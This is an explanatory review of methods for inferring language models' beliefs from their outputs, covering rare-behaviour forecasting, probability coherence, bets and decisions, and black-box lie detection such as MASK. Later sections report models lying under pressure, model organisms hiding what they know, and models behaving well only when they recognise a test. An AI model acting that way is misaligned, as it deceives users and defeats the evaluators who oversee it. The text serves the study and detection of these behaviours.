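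### Forecasting rare answers

A model that almost always affirms a claim might deny it in response to one prompt in 100,000. Testing 100,000 prompts many times each is expensive, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict the worst case from a much smaller set. The method was designed for safety testing, where a company may try a few thousand prompts before release and answer billions after it.

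Jones and colleagues start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour in question. This probability is very low for most prompts, but they found that the highest value in a set often grows in a regular way as the set gets larger. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is, and extend the line to get the forecast. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line under fairly general conditions.

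For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 0.01% among 100 prompts and 0.1% among 1,000. The values of −ln *p* are 9.21 and 6.91, so the tenfold increase in prompts multiplied −ln *p* by 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18 for 10,000 prompts, a probability of 0.56%, and once more gives 3.89 for 100,000 prompts, a probability of 2.1%. The user can therefore forecast a risk of about 2% without having seen any prompt above 0.1%.

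Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using several Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tested, the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

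Most of these experiments relied on log-probabilities of text the researchers chose, which outsiders can rarely get. A smaller experiment used only replies sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in all. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5. At the price given earlier for a short answer with 500 tokens of reasoning, a million replies would cost about $12,800. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping prompts early if they are unlikely to be among the top ten, since the forecast uses only those.

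The forecast depends on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and it assumes future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Someone who deliberately searches for a wording that makes the model deny a claim may find one much sooner than forecast.

It also concerns the worst of many prompts. To estimate the probability of a rare answer to one fixed prompt, an outsider still needs the 30,000 calls. People with internal access can use a more efficient method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes one that uses the model's activations to steer sampling towards the rare event, and suggests that its estimates could be used in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

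## Inferring a belief from stated probabilities and choices

A user who has no log-probabilities and doesn't want to pay for hundreds of samples can ask the model for a number. This takes one call and works with any API that returns text. Smolin and Wilder ask a model to estimate the probability that a patient has chronic kidney disease, telling it to give its reasoning first and then write a number between 0 and 1 in a fixed format. A similar request about the rivers might return 0.40.

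The user then needs some reason to think that 0.40 measures a belief. Checking whether the model's stated probabilities are consistent with one another, and whether they predict its choices, is more useful here than comparing 0.40 with the facts, which won't provide such a reason. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith, and that a model's stated probabilities may not reflect whatever governs its decisions.

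### Coherence between stated probabilities

The simplest tests are the coherence checks described earlier. The probabilities a model states for a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and a paraphrase of the claim should get the same probability as the original.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested whether models' probability judgments satisfy identities, equations that hold for any coherent set of probabilities, such as P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). The models often violated the identities in ways that resembled human errors. When asked for the same judgment repeatedly, the models gave answers that varied most for events of middling probability, as human judgments do. A frequency counted from a few samples also varies most at middling probabilities, because its variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Zhu and Griffiths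 therefore compare the models to a theory that people judge probabilities by mentally drawing a few samples.

Newer models do better, at least within one conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether the probabilities a model gives for all possible outcomes add up to 1, whether it rates a broader event at least as likely as a narrower one it includes, and whether it gives two descriptions of the same event the same probability. Stronger models mostly passed when all the questions were asked in one conversation, but answers from separate conversations often broke these rules.

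The dialogue results are weaker evidence of a stable belief. Once a model has written 0.40 for the Amazon, that number is in its context, and it can simply subtract it from 1. Separate conversations remove this shortcut, but the model reasons afresh in each one, so a single pair of answers may be inconsistent by chance. It is therefore better to ask each question in several separate conversations and compare the averages.

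*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asks models the same questions repeatedly, using questions chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain conflicting answers. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did, so results from those fine-tuned models may not carry over to commercial ones.

Yamin and colleagues used a more demanding test, which checks whether a model's probabilities satisfy the law of iterated expectation. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to some claim about where the Amazon begins, and puts the probability that the Amazon is longer at 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. These numbers imply an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 that the Amazon is longer. If the model states 0.40 when asked for that probability directly, the error is 0.10,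 a quarter of the stated value.

Yamin and colleagues ran this test on medical cases, with a patient's attributes in place of the river's source. The language models were typically much less consistent than ordinary statistical models trained on the real patient data. No language model was best in every case, and doing well on tests of decisions didn't necessarily mean doing well on this one. Yamin and colleagues don't take the inconsistency as proof that the stated numbers are insincere, since a person can act on beliefs that don't quite obey the laws of probability.

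### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem specifies how far evidence should move a belief. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A probability of 0.40 means odds of 2 to 3. If a new survey's result is three times as probable if the Amazon is longer than if it is not, the odds become 6 to 3, a probability of 0.67. The user can ask the model for the first probability and the likelihood ratio, calculate the second probability, and compare it with the one the model states after reading about the survey.

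*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between models' belief updates and those Bayes' theorem predicts, and finds that it is higher in larger pre-trained models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that models didn't update accurately without reasoning, even in a simple setting with an exact solution.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for a model to take evidence into account by measuring the "information processing gap", the deviation from a Bayesian update. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian calculation.

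This is surprising, because Bayes' theorem gives the best possible update if its inputs are right. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' numbers are often wrong. In the rivers example, the model might state a likelihood ratio of 3 when the right one is 1.2. Bayes' theorem then gives 0.67, while the right answer is 0.44. A model that ignored its own stated ratio and answered 0.45 would fail the coherence test but be nearly correct. So a failed test shows that the stated numbers are inconsistent, but not which of them is furthest from what the model believes.

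### Bets, searches and challenges

A model's stated probabilities could be coherent and still be unrelated to its behaviour. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) looked for this mismatch in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, testing seven models, four of them closed (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

They began with a fair coin, to check that the models understood betting. Each model had $100 and could bet in a market that put the probability of heads at 25%. A ticket that pays a dollar on heads then costs 25 cents but pays 50 cents on average. To maximise its expected winnings, the model should bet all $100 on heads. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, which makes large losses especially bad, it should bet a third of the money on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models found the best bet every time, and every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the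 right side.

The researchers then used real forecasting questions from the site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They first obtained each model's probability, either as a stated number or from log-probabilities. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the market's odds and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero.

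The market's odds are also evidence, so a forecaster might reasonably revise her probability after seeing them. This explains small bets better than reversed ones. Suppose a model states 70% and then learns that the market gives 40%. If it moves partway towards the market, to 50%, it should still bet "yes", though less. It would have to move below 40% to justify betting "no". Noise could explain some reversals when the two probabilities are close, but the models' bets weren't random, since their choice of side correlated at about 90% between the two kinds of utility. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models acted consistently, but that their actions didn't match their measured confidence.

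The second experiment used trivia questions. The models could answer directly or call a search tool that they were told was reliable, and the prompt asked them to search only if unsure. A consistent model should search more often when its stated confidence is low. The models generally did so, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure it was close to zero. In the third experiment, the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed its answer. Models kept confident answers somewhat more often than doubtful ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were clearly the most consistent, while the Gemini models were no more consistent than the small open-weight ones.

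Averaged over the experiments, consistency had a correlation of only 0.17 with calibration, compared with 0.51 with accuracy on the task. These correlations are rough because they come from only seven models, but they give no reason to assume that a well-calibrated model acts on the probabilities it states.

Other experiments give mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models choose which contracts to take on, and their choices are approximately rational given the chances of success they report. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that when wrong answers carry heavy penalties, models keep answering even when their stated confidence is too low to justify it. For example, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. At 60% confidence, answering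 loses three points on average. The models' stated confidence was informative, and a simple rule based on it would have done much better than the models did. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that in a game with hidden information, a model's action can disagree with the belief it states at the moment of acting.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models that didn't use reasoning answer a question and report their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The reported confidence reflected the model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer was right. This makes it less useful for detecting errors, but it may help predict the model's behaviour.

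### Testing a stated belief without knowing the model's aims

Pal and colleagues told the models what to maximise. If the models were pursuing something else, their bets would be misleading evidence of their beliefs. Suppose a model declines a bet that gains one point if the Amazon is longer and loses one if it isn't. It may believe the claim has less than a 50% chance of being true, or it may believe the chance is 60% but treat a loss as twice as bad as an equal gain, which gives the bet an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the general point that different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choice.

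Yamin and colleagues found two tests that avoid this problem. They apply to any agent that roughly maximises its expected utility, whatever it values and however random its choices are. The only other assumption is that an action's utility depends only on the action and the true state, here whether the patient is ill. Without that assumption, one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent likes what it did.

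The first test is sufficiency. If the stated probability contains all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, its decision shouldn't add any. For example, among patients to whom the model gives a 30% chance of heart disease, 45% of those it diagnoses with the disease might have it, compared with 20% of those it doesn't. The decisions would then contain information that the stated 30% leaves out.

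The second test is monotonicity. As the stated probability *p* rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. Let *q*ₐ(*p*) be the probability of choosing action *a*, and *d*ₐ the action's value if the patient is ill minus its value if the patient is well. Then

Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ

should never fall as *p* rises. The values *d*ₐ are unknown, so the researchers look for any set of values that satisfies the condition.

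Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They took 200 cases from each and repeated every request five times. The models were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning. In one conversation they asked the model for a probability, and in a separate one they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

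All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the decision as a second input:

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% |
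| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |

The stronger models' stated probabilities captured most of the information behind their decisions. Average results ranged from 2% on the fever task to 16% on the heart disease task. Recalibrating the probabilities against the true outcomes didn't make them pass.

The models did better on monotonicity. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version in which choices never move the wrong way, and one, Llama on fever, clearly failed.

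The researchers also told the models that their stated probabilities would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honest reports. This changed the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as asking again would have, but it changed Llama's much more.

Yamin and colleagues prove that black-box access allows only these two tests in this setting. If a model passes both, some roughly rational agent that really held the stated belief could have produced the same reports and choices. They describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove the stated belief than to proving it.

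The sufficiency failures may exaggerate the gap between stated and actual beliefs. The model reasoned separately to produce the probability and the decision. If each is a noisy reading of the same belief, the decision will add information even when the model doesn't misreport its belief, just as two thermometers give more information than one. One way to allow for this is to treat every answer as noisy and estimate the belief behind all of them.

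### One latent number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder do this with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and considers screening for kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. Each case has one yes-or-no fact the model doesn't know.

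For each case, the model receives 16 prompts in separate conversations:

| Type of prompt | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Five-option judgments | 2 | "Very unlikely" to "Very likely"; one of five probability ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5% |
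| Bet | 4 | Gain 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with error costs | 4 | A missed case costs 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as much as needless screening |

The last three rows present the same choices in different words. A bet that gains *r* points or loses one has an expected value of *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). The threshold is one third when *r* = 2 and 20% when *r* = 4. If a model responds differently to prompts that present the same choice, the wording must be responsible.

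The statistical model assumes that each case has one latent number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. Given *z*, the 16 answers are independent. For each yes-or-no decision,

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)) and *a* = 1 means acting, for example by screening the patient. The slope *β* is always positive, so a higher belief makes action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) = −*α*/*β*, which gives the belief at which its decision switches.

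Suppose *β* = 4 and the decision switches at a probability of one third. The logit of one third is −0.693, so *α* = 4 × 0.693 = 2.77. A patient with *z* = 0.4 has a logit of −0.405, so the right-hand side is 2.77 − 1.62 = 1.15, which gives a 76% chance of acting. At *z* = 0.2 the chance is only 6%. With *β* = 1 and the same switching point, the chances would be 57% and 33%, so the belief would be a much weaker predictor of the decision.

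Stated probabilities follow a Beta distribution, Beta(*zφ*, (1 − *z*)*φ*). Its mean is *z*, and a larger *φ* means less scatter. With *z* = 0.4 and *φ* = 20, the stated probabilities have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.11.

One can infer *z* by working backwards from the model's answers. Suppose *z* is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 before the model answers. The model then accepts a bet with a threshold of one third and declines one with a threshold of one half, with *β* = 4 for both. The probability of this pair of answers is 0.06 if *z* is 0.2, 0.63 if it is 0.4, and 0.16 if it is 0.6. Dividing 0.63 by the sum of the three gives a 74% probability that *z* is 0.4. Smolin and Wilder do the same with a continuous range of values and up to 16 answers.

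### How well the latent number predicts

Almost any data will fit some statistical model, so Smolin and Wilder tested theirs on new cases. They first estimated *α*, *β* and *φ* from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability judgments alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions alone and predicted the judgments. They ran both tests on seven open-weight models and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

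They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ordered correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and *z* explained 60% to 90% of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Using two latent numbers per case or more flexible curves made almost no difference to the predictions. If the answers had depended on several unrelated tendencies, the second number should have improved the predictions.

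The predictions also held for kinds of prompt that were not used to fit the statistical model. Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two of the three wordings and predicted choices under the third. They then did the same with the three domains, for example predicting a language model's bets on werewolves from its choices in the other two domains, which included screening decisions. For the most capable language models, the statistical model still ranked choices almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance.

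For someone with a limited budget, the most useful result is that one well-designed question, which asks a capable model to state a probability, recovers most of what the other fifteen would add. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on that probability alone with predictions based on all the other available answers. They calculated the share as the first concordance's excess over 0.5 divided by the second's. If all the answers gave 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or 92%. The actual share was over 90% in the best models and much lower in weak ones.

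These results seem to conflict with those of Pal and colleagues, but the experiments differed in several ways. Pal and colleagues tested older models and compared each bet with what the stated probability required. Smolin and Wilder mainly tested whether one answer predicts another, so a model that always demanded better odds than it should would still be predictable. All of their prompts also told the model to reason first. A model deciding whether the risk exceeds 20% may well write "about 25%" in its reasoning and then compare the two numbers. The decision is then partly a second stated probability, so its agreement with the first is less impressive. Pal and colleagues suggest reducing the inconsistency by asking a model to state its belief before it acts.

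### Framing effects

A model's decisions can be predictable even when they don't follow the instructions. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the threshold in each prompt with the value of *z* at which the model switched its decision. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, while the smaller Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were noticeably further off.

The weaker models' switching points also depended on the wording. They often required a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision about screening. Risk aversion could explain this, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether it is irrational. The strongest models showed little of it.

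A weak model that states 60% and rejects a bet at two to one may therefore still have something like a degree of belief. Its answers all rise and fall with one underlying number, but it uses different scales to convert that number into probabilities and into bets. Its stated 60% is more useful for comparing cases than as a probability.

### Beliefs that form during reasoning

The sixteen answers come from separate conversations, each with its own reasoning. Smolin and Wilder tested how much that reasoning matters with two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, each model wrote five separate chains of reasoning without being asked for a number. They then continued each chain five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 answers for each model in each domain.

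The correlations of around 0.5 mentioned earlier came from this experiment. They mean that shared reasoning explained about half of the variance within a case. If one chain of reasoning is mostly about a player's evasive remarks and another is mostly about the lack of evidence against him, the model may state a probability near 0.7 after the first and near 0.4 after the second.

In another experiment, they put all 16 prompts after each of 20 chains per case. Answers usually predicted other answers after the same chain better than they predicted answers after a different chain. Predictions across chains were still generally better than guessing. So *z* partly reflects the model in general and partly the particular conversation. To learn what the model generally believes about the rivers, a user should average over new conversations. Explaining why an agent acted as it did requires answers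 given in the agent's own context.

### Limits of the method

The method needs many cases because the statistical model has, by a rough count, more than 40 numbers to estimate for each language model and domain. Sixteen answers about two rivers are too few to estimate them. The user would need a few hundred similar questions, such as comparisons of other rivers and mountains, to infer *z* for the Amazon. Concordance measures how well *z* ranks cases against each other, and telling a patient at 5% risk from one at 60% is easier than establishing whether the model's belief about one patient is 0.40 or 0.45.

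Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions about facts with two possible values, and they leave longer tasks for future work. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) follows reasoning models through a series of experiments and finds that their stated beliefs correlate well with what they choose to test next. But the models overreacted to new data, so a belief measured at the start of a long task may soon be out of date.

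The stated probabilities set the scale of *z*, because the statistical model assumes that they average out to *z*. If a language model halved every probability it stated, a belief of 0.40 would appear as *z* = 0.20. Its decisions could reveal this, since a model told to act above one third would seem to switch at about 0.17. The close match between instructed and actual thresholds in GPT-5.6 Terra is evidence against such a distortion in that model. But if a language model also halved the probability whenever it reasoned about a decision, the two scales would agree and the halving would be undetectable.

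Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. A representationalist would take *z* as at most evidence of such a state. The language model might instead be tracking what a typical doctor would say about each patient, which would also produce steady answers to all 16 prompts.

Some evidence suggests that a model's text and internal states can differ. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares beliefs read from inside models with the beliefs the models stated over repeated rounds of a game. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem considerably more closely than the stated ones. In settings like this, a *z* inferred from text could accurately summarize what the model writes but be a worse guide to the information it has.

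Every test in this section also assumes that the model answers honestly. If a model based all 16 answers on the same false number, its answers would be highly predictable, but *z* would be wrong.

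## When the model may misreport what it believes

Suppose two closed models both say that the Amazon is longer than the Nile. Model A believes it. Model B believes that the Nile is longer, but on every prompt a tester can send, it answers exactly as A would. A tester with access to one of them wants to know which one it is. She can't find out from its outputs, for the following reasons:

1. All her evidence consists of transcripts, meaning her prompts and the model's replies, plus log-probabilities if the API returns them.
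2. Whatever prompts she sends, including ones she chooses after reading earlier replies, A and B produce each possible set of replies with the same probability.
3. She may count answers, fit a latent belief or have another model read the transcripts, but her result depends only on the transcripts. It therefore has the same distribution for A and B.
4. If her method accuses B of misreporting 90% of the time, it also accuses A 90% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5.

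More prompts don't help, because the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses stays at 1 however many transcripts she collects.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of this for alignment, meaning whether a model follows the norms its developers intend. He assumes that testing is finite, that the model can pick up cues about whether it is being tested, and that models which act on those cues are among the possibilities. Good behaviour in the tests then can't identify a single hypothesis about the model, only a set of hypotheses that predict the same test results. He stresses that such tests are still informative.

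Suppose a tester thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is honest, a 9% chance that it misreports only under pressure, and a 1% chance that it misreports on every prompt. She puts it under pressure many times and its answers never change. This rules out the second possibility, so her confidence that the model is honest rises to 90/91, or 98.9%. The chance that it always misreports rises to 1.1%, and no further transcript can reduce it.

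How much she should worry about the 1.1% depends on why she started with 1%. A developer has little reason to train a model to misreport the lengths of rivers, and a model is unlikely to learn to do so by accident. Training seems more likely to distort what a model says about its own abilities, its aims or the company that made it.

### Inputs on which the two models differ

On the interpretationist account, B disbelieves the claim only if it acts on that disbelief for some inputs, so detecting the disbelief depends on whether the tester can reach those inputs. On the representationalist account, B may disbelieve the claim without acting on that disbelief for any input, though this is less plausible if the model has to use its belief to produce text.

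Sometimes the tester can reach these inputs easily. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 "model organisms", models given a deliberate flaw to test detection methods. Some of these models assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks directly, the model replies that it has no information. But when the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender, it writes the feminine "allée".

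On a set of such indirect tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the assumption 78% of the time and those based on Qwen 3.5 27B 60% of the time, including cases where it appeared only in their reasoning. Someone studying the rivers could similarly ask a model to plan boat trips along the full length of both and compare how much fuel it orders for each.

Other inputs are harder to reach. Model B might act on its real belief only in rare situations, or only when it has good evidence that nobody is testing it, such as months of a real company's emails. A tester who sees no contradiction in thousands of random prompts can conclude that contradictions are rare among prompts of that kind, but she learns little about other kinds.

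Santos-Grueiro demonstrates his result with a small Llama model that behaves perfectly when a prompt explicitly signals an evaluation and behaves differently when the signal is only implicit. A tester could catch this model by sending both kinds of prompt. The demonstration shows that a model's behaviour can depend on signs of testing, but not that real models hide their beliefs from every prompt a tester could write.

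### Comparing answers with and without pressure

The best-known black-box test for lying is *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. It counts a lie when the model contradicts this belief under pressure.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each contains a proposition, the correct answer, a human-written "pressure prompt" meant to encourage lying, and neutral questions. For example, a neutral question asks whether visitors can see living woolly mammoths at the San Diego Zoo. A pressure prompt on the same subject might give the model the job of selling zoo tickets.

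The procedure has three steps:

1. Send the pressure prompt once. Separately, ask the neutral question three times. If the answers agree and the proposition is a yes-or-no one, ask two related questions as a further check. If any of the answers conflict, record that the model has no belief.
2. Have a second language model work out which answer to the proposition each reply commits to, if any.
3. Compare the answers with a simple program. A mismatch counts as a lie. An evasive reply does not, and neither does a reply from a model with no clear belief.

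On a sample of 150 examples, this process agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had answered in its assigned role, Ren and colleagues also took it out of that role and asked whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they compared.

In a test of 30 models, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty across 27 models.

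Scores have since risen a great deal. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses the 500 private examples and scores honesty as the percentage in which the model did not lie. In October 2026 the scores ran from about 42 to 96. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.3, o1-pro 61.6 and DeepSeek-R1 57.3. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary by hugobowne, reports Anthropic's own results as 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

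Not every newer model does well. According to the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a 50% limit on dishonesty and a week later announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training a model to be honest reduced its rate of lying. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on "MASK-Rectified", a variant whose scores may not be comparable with those from the original MASK.

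Small differences between high scores mean little, given how often the automatic labels disagree with people's. The prompt writers also developed the pressure prompts against particular older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, which may make those models look worse. Vagueness improves the honesty score, because evasive responses and those from models without a clear belief all count as not lying. Scale Labs reports that these make up between about 25% and 35% of responses. The post that announced the benchmark, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, acknowledges that they include lies of omission.

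### What MASK can't detect

MASK relies on the neutral answer being honest. If a model also misreports its belief under neutral prompts, the comparison can produce the wrong label. The table shows the possibilities for a model that believes the answer is "No":

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | MASK's label | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Honest | The model was honest both times |
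| No | Yes | Lie | The model lied under pressure |
| Yes | Yes | Honest | The model lied both times |
| Yes | No | Lie | The model lied only in its neutral answer |

The model organisms that deny knowing the user's gender belong in the third row if they keep denying it under pressure. The two related questions might reveal that they do know, as the French translation did. But MASK would then record them as having no belief and still count them as not lying.

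This also makes rising scores harder to interpret. Training could raise a model's score by making it honest under pressure, or by making it give the same false answer with and without pressure. The first seems much more likely for ordinary facts, such as those about zoos, because giving false answers even without pressure would make the model worse at answering questions. That reason is weaker for facts about the model itself, because few users can check them.

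MASK also does not record how strongly a model favours an answer, and its designers left out widely disputed questions. A model that is 60% sure about a fact but claims to be certain would pass if it made the same claim under pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

### Unrelated follow-up questions

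Another approach is to look for signs of lying in what the model says next. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which a model had just lied or told the truth, then asked it 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the statement. Some were about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?", some were factual, and others had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They asked each question in a fresh copy of the original conversation, so earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. They then used logistic regression to convert a weighted sum of the answers into an estimated probability that the original statement was a lie.

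They trained the detector only on GPT-3.5, using answers the model gave when told to lie or be honest. The detector separated lies from truths almost perfectly on new questions and topics. It also worked on four versions of GPT-3 that they fine-tuned to lie, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 1.0.

The AUROC was lower in other tests. It fell to 0.76 when GPT-3.5 played roles that gave it a reason to lie, such as a salesperson with a quota, and to 0.42, worse than guessing, when the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. Asking GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" was useless because it never answered yes.

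Using log-probabilities nearly always helped. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 on a follow-up question after a true statement and 0.70 after a lie. At temperature 0 it answers "Yes" both times, but the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rises from 0.41 to 0.85. For lies about a single topic, a detector that used only the questions with no right answer scored 0.99 with log-probabilities and 0.55 without them.

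The method has worked on some kinds of lies but not others. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the log-probability version with 50 questions and tested it on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. It worked when prompts induced the models to lie about trivia, and generally worked better on more capable models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Median balanced accuracy was 0.50 on their model organisms, compared with 0.85 for prompted lies on the models these were built from. The AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.62.

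Fine-tuning doesn't seem to be the only cause, because the detector was also close to chance when a prompt alone told the model to hide the same secret about the user's gender. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that their detector's output correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the probability that the model would lie again, and a model that hides one fact but is honest about everything else may have no tendency to lie again. This could be part of the explanation but not all of it, because the original detector worked on GPT-3.5's lies about a single topic.

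Cost is a smaller problem. If the API returns only text, a user would have to estimate the log-probabilities from repeated answers, which Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested but didn't test. Sampling 246 answers to each of fifty questions takes 12,300 calls per suspected lie, which would cost about $4 on Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off and very short conversations.

Every such detector's score depends on how researchers decide which statements are lies. Pacchiardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as a lie if the model gives the right one to an ordinary question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a study of lie detection at different levels of access, similarly requires that the model otherwise answers correctly. Like MASK, both definitions rely on the model answering neutral questions honestly.

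No such answer exists for a model trained to make one false claim everywhere. The model might know the claim is false, have come to believe it, or produce it by reflex without believing anything. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They verified their own model organisms by checking that the hidden belief appeared in the model's reasoning. They point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can identify some other way, and a detector's score on those lies is weak evidence of how well it would work on a model like B.

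### When a model recognises a test

Comparing a model's answers in different situations assumes that it treats the test like any other conversation. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, weakens this assumption.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of pressure prompts as tests and never lies on those, but lies on half of the rest. Its measured lying rate is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If it believes that only 10% of real conversations with similar pressure are tests, it lies in 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, of those conversations. Ren and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise by avoiding obvious signs, such as a firm called "ABC Company".

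Models have been fairly good at recognising tests since at least 2025. That year, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, reported how well models could distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability increased with model size, roughly as a power law, in the Llama, Gemma and Phi models it tested. More capable models may therefore be harder to test in this way.

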